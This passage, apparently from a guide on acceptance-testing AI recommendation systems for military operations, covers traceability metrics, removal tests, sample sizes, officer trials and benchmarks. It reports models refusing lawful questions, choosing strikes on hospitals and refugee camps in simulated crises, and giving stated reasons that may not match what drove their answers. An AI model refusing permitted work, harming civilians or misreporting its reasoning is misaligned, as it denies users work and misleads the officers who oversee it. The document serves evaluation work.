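The legal adviser sees nine rules, almost all relevant, and has no reason to suspect that four are missing. The adviser loses a minute checking the wrongly cited rule, but if the system misses a rule, an armed escort could pass a school without approval. To find the missing four, the adviser would have to read the 31 rules that the system did not cite.

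Software engineers have the same problem when they link requirements to code. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) therefore reports the F2 score, which combines the two measures and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 0.70

In *TraceLLM* (2026), language models recovered about 60% to 70% of traceability links, which the researchers considered too low to use without human oversight. They also note that some engineers care more about precision than recall, particularly in safety-critical work, because wrong links destroy trust. For example, a legal adviser who keeps finding irrelevant rules among the links may stop checking them.

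None of these scores distinguishes an important rule from a trivial one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give a critical requirement 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. Suppose three of the 12 rules are critical, five are important and four are slightly important, for a total of 60 points. A system that misses the four least important rules scores 52 out of 60, or 0.87. One that misses the three critical rules and one important rule scores 28, or 0.47. Recall is 0.67 in both cases. Even a good weighted average should not excuse a missed prohibition, so testers should report each missed prohibition individually.

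For evidence, testers also have to check whether the cited source supports the claim and whether it is the right source. A system can score well on the first check by citing last week's report that the road was clear, even if a newer report is the right source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) multiplies the two scores, so a system whose citations support 90% of its claims but include only half of the correct sources gets 0.45. The conclusion needs a separate score because an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it (*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, 2026).

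### Comparing stated reasons with removal tests

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts the documents given to a model by whether the answer cited them and whether removing them changed the answer or its citations. Testers can sort the inputs to a recommendation in the same way, by whether the trace cites them and whether removing them changes the recommendation or the inputs the trace cites. With 50 cases of 20 inputs each, they would have 1,000 inputs to sort.

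| | Removal changed the result | Removal changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cited in the trace | 150 | 50 |
| Not cited | 30 | 770 |

Of the 200 inputs the trace cited, 75% had an effect on the result. Of the 180 inputs that had an effect, the trace cited 83%. The other 30 are the most worrying, because they influenced the result and a reader of the trace would not know. Overall agreement is 92%, but that figure is misleading because most of the inputs were neither cited nor influential.

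Faizan and Alharthi set the threshold for "changed" separately for each question, in a way that labels about half of the documents influential whatever their real effect. A better threshold would count only changes larger than the usual variation between runs.

Removal tests also require many runs. Faizan and Alharthi scored 7,405 questions but switched off the removals for the full run, because ten documents per question meant eleven runs instead of one. With 20 inputs per case and 20 repeats, the 50 cases above need 21,000 runs. A scoring program can finish these quickly, but a language-model planner that takes a minute per run would need about 15 days on one machine. To reduce the number of runs, testers could remove inputs in groups first, then test individual inputs only in the groups that had an effect.

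### How many cases are enough

Suppose a recommendation depends on four links, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of traces with no error is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

With ten links, the share of wholly correct traces falls to 60%. But errors often occur together, since one wrong map can spoil several links, and then more traces are wholly correct than multiplying the links' accuracy rates would suggest. Testers should therefore count wholly correct traces directly.

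A small test with no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

| Cases | Highest plausible rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
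| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If 50 test cases all pass, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures, or 473 with one failure. The testers have to set the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good can eventually get there by chance.

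The cases must also differ from one another, because three hundred convoys past the same school mostly test one rule on one map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent three to five hours checking and annotating each historical battle scenario in *WARBENCH*. At that rate, 300 cases would take 900 to 1,500 hours. A coded clause such as Rule 4 takes much less work to test, because a program can generate thousands of routes and calculate the right verdict from the distance. Experts can then spend their time on evidence and on rules that need judgement.

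### Testing the trace with people

Traceability is of little use if nobody notices errors. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) likewise calls for evaluation methods that cover human factors as well as accuracy.

Suppose 20 officers each judge 40 recommendations, ten of which contain planted errors. Each officer sees the trace for half of the recommendations, and that half varies between officers so that every recommendation is judged both with and without the trace. The testers record how many planted errors each officer catches, how long they take, and how many sound recommendations they reject, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every error.

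In a hypothetical test, officers catch 60 of 100 errors with the trace, taking 4 minutes per recommendation, and 40 of 100 without it, taking 2 minutes. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, and probably more, since one officer's judgements tend to resemble each other. The trace appears to help officers catch errors, but whether it stops more errors per hour depends on the workload. Suppose a headquarters has one reviewer and receives 30 recommendations an hour, 3 of them wrong. With the trace, the reviewer has time to check only 15 and stops 0.9 errors an hour on average (1.5 × 0.6). Without it, the reviewer can check all 30 and stops 1.2 (3 × 0.4). At 15 recommendations an hour and the same error rate, the trace is better, at 0.9 against 0.6. Testers therefore need to report the catch rate and the time together, and run the test at the pace the unit expects.

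The next stage of testing is an exercise. Nagy, a US Navy research engineer, argues in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (2022) that software that recommends courses of action should perform well in wargames and then in live operational tests before anyone deploys it. He also wants the software to learn from the wargames, so some of them would have to be kept back for testing. His measure is how often following the recommendation succeeds. This is useful for judging the plans, but it doesn't test the traces, because a convoy can arrive safely for reasons other than those in the recommendation's trace.

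### What the military benchmarks measure

A unit could save work by using published tests, but none of those available scores the whole trace.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which governs the conduct of US defence staff. Three language models drafted the questions from extracts of these texts, and people checked the answers against the source. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The paper mentions 21 models but lists results for 20.

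The published sample questions have three options each, so guessing would score about 33%. In one, a strike will probably kill 15 civilians. The two wrong answers are easy to rule out: that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful, and that civilian deaths never restrict an attack. The models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Some also refused to answer lawful questions, though the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. Johns and colleagues say that a good score shows competence on structured questions, not readiness for autonomous use. A correct answer shows that a model can identify a rule when asked about it, but tracing a recommendation also requires it to identify which rules apply without being asked.

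WARBENCH comes closer to that. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to write a course of action. They measured how often the recommendations complied with the law of armed conflict and how many of the applicable legal constraints the models named (rule recall).

| Model | Complied | Named the constraint | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
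| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

All nine models complied somewhat more often than they named the constraint, so some recommendations seem to have been lawful without the model stating the reason, perhaps by luck. A model can also name a constraint that had no influence on its plan. Li and colleagues did not run removal tests, so their figures aren't enough to tell how often either happened. They also did not measure precision, so a model could raise its score by listing every constraint it knows.

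Three of the models under test also did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers. On a sample of 27 cases, the models Li and colleagues tried as judges matched human experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without them. This is a good reason to write checklists, although the sample is small.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied behaviour over time by running 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30 that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target at least once in 16.7% of its runs and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%, with GPT-4o in between.

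Those percentages count whole runs, and each run allowed up to 252 choices. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or roughly one choice in 70. A test of 50 single decisions would often miss a fault that rare, but the fault appeared in most of the simulations. The 16.7% is only 5 runs out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 34%. The models wrote out their reasoning at every turn, but Drinkall evaluated only the actions and saved the reasoning for later research.

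All three studies therefore test whether answers comply with the rules, not whether the stated reasons produced the answers. DeonticBench, which scores civilian legal cases, doesn't test that either. Newer models have also replaced most of those the three studies tested. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the best of the 20, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions, so recall is still the weaker side. The study had no human-written briefs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a tired staff would do better.

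### Language models against officers

Testers need a human baseline to know whether a score is good. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave ten battle scenarios to three language models and six military officers, from second lieutenants to colonels. The researchers removed names, dates and places from the scenarios and checked that the models could not identify the battles. They scored the answers by precision and recall against each scenario's list of 30 known facts about what happened and why.

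| Participant | F1 score (precision and recall weighted equally) |
|---|---|
| Best officer, a captain | 0.893 |
| Colonels, average of two | 0.879 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.865 |
| Junior officers, average of two | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

The best model came close to the colonels, but the study had only six officers and no significance tests, so the gap of 0.019 between the best officer and the best model could easily be chance. The models answered each scenario five times, and only the fifth answer counted. The researchers say in one place that they fixed this choice in advance, and in another that the fifth answer was consistently the most complete. If they chose it for its completeness, the choice favoured the models.

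The scenarios came from a company that makes miniature wargames. At least one, a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain, never happened, so its known facts can only have come from the game. The two graders did agree well, with a kappa of 0.77. The useful part for an acceptance test is the method, in which officers and software answer the same cases and graders don't know which answers came from the software.

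### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system, one set of rules and one kind of operation.

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The language model, its instructions or its hardware | All cases, including the removal tests |
| The rules of engagement | Every rule case, after the legal adviser has updated the correct answers |
| The theatre | New cases with local maps, roads, sensors and allies, plus a sample of the old ones |
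| The display | The test with officers |

Chupilkin warns that suppliers can alter a model without changing its name, so he stored the exact model and supplier with every answer. Small computers often need a compressed copy of the model, which can behave differently. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its usual precision, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. A unit that tests the full model at headquarters therefore can't assume the results apply to a compressed copy on a tablet.

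If brigade widens the distance in Rule 4, the correct verdict for some routes changes from "permitted" to "permitted if approved". Testers who forget to update the expected answers will mark the new, correct verdict as an error.

A model can behave differently in a new theatre even when the facts stay the same. In Drinkall's simulations, only the name of the region differed, yet Gemini-2.5 chose strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, about 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. He found no clear regional difference for purely civilian targets. A real deployment changes much more than the name. The image software may not have been trained on images of the local woods, and the map may not show every school.

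Comparing two versions case by case can reveal a change that the totals hide. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 cases and the new one passes 261. From the totals alone, that drop of three percentage points could be noise. If the new version failed 12 cases that the old one passed and passed only 3 that the old one failed, the drop is harder to attribute to chance, because two equally good versions would differ at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

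Between full tests, the unit can run 20 fixed cases every morning. If an unannounced update breaks one case in ten, at least one of the 20 will fail about 88% of the time. The cases should stay off the internet, because a later model may otherwise learn the answers in training.
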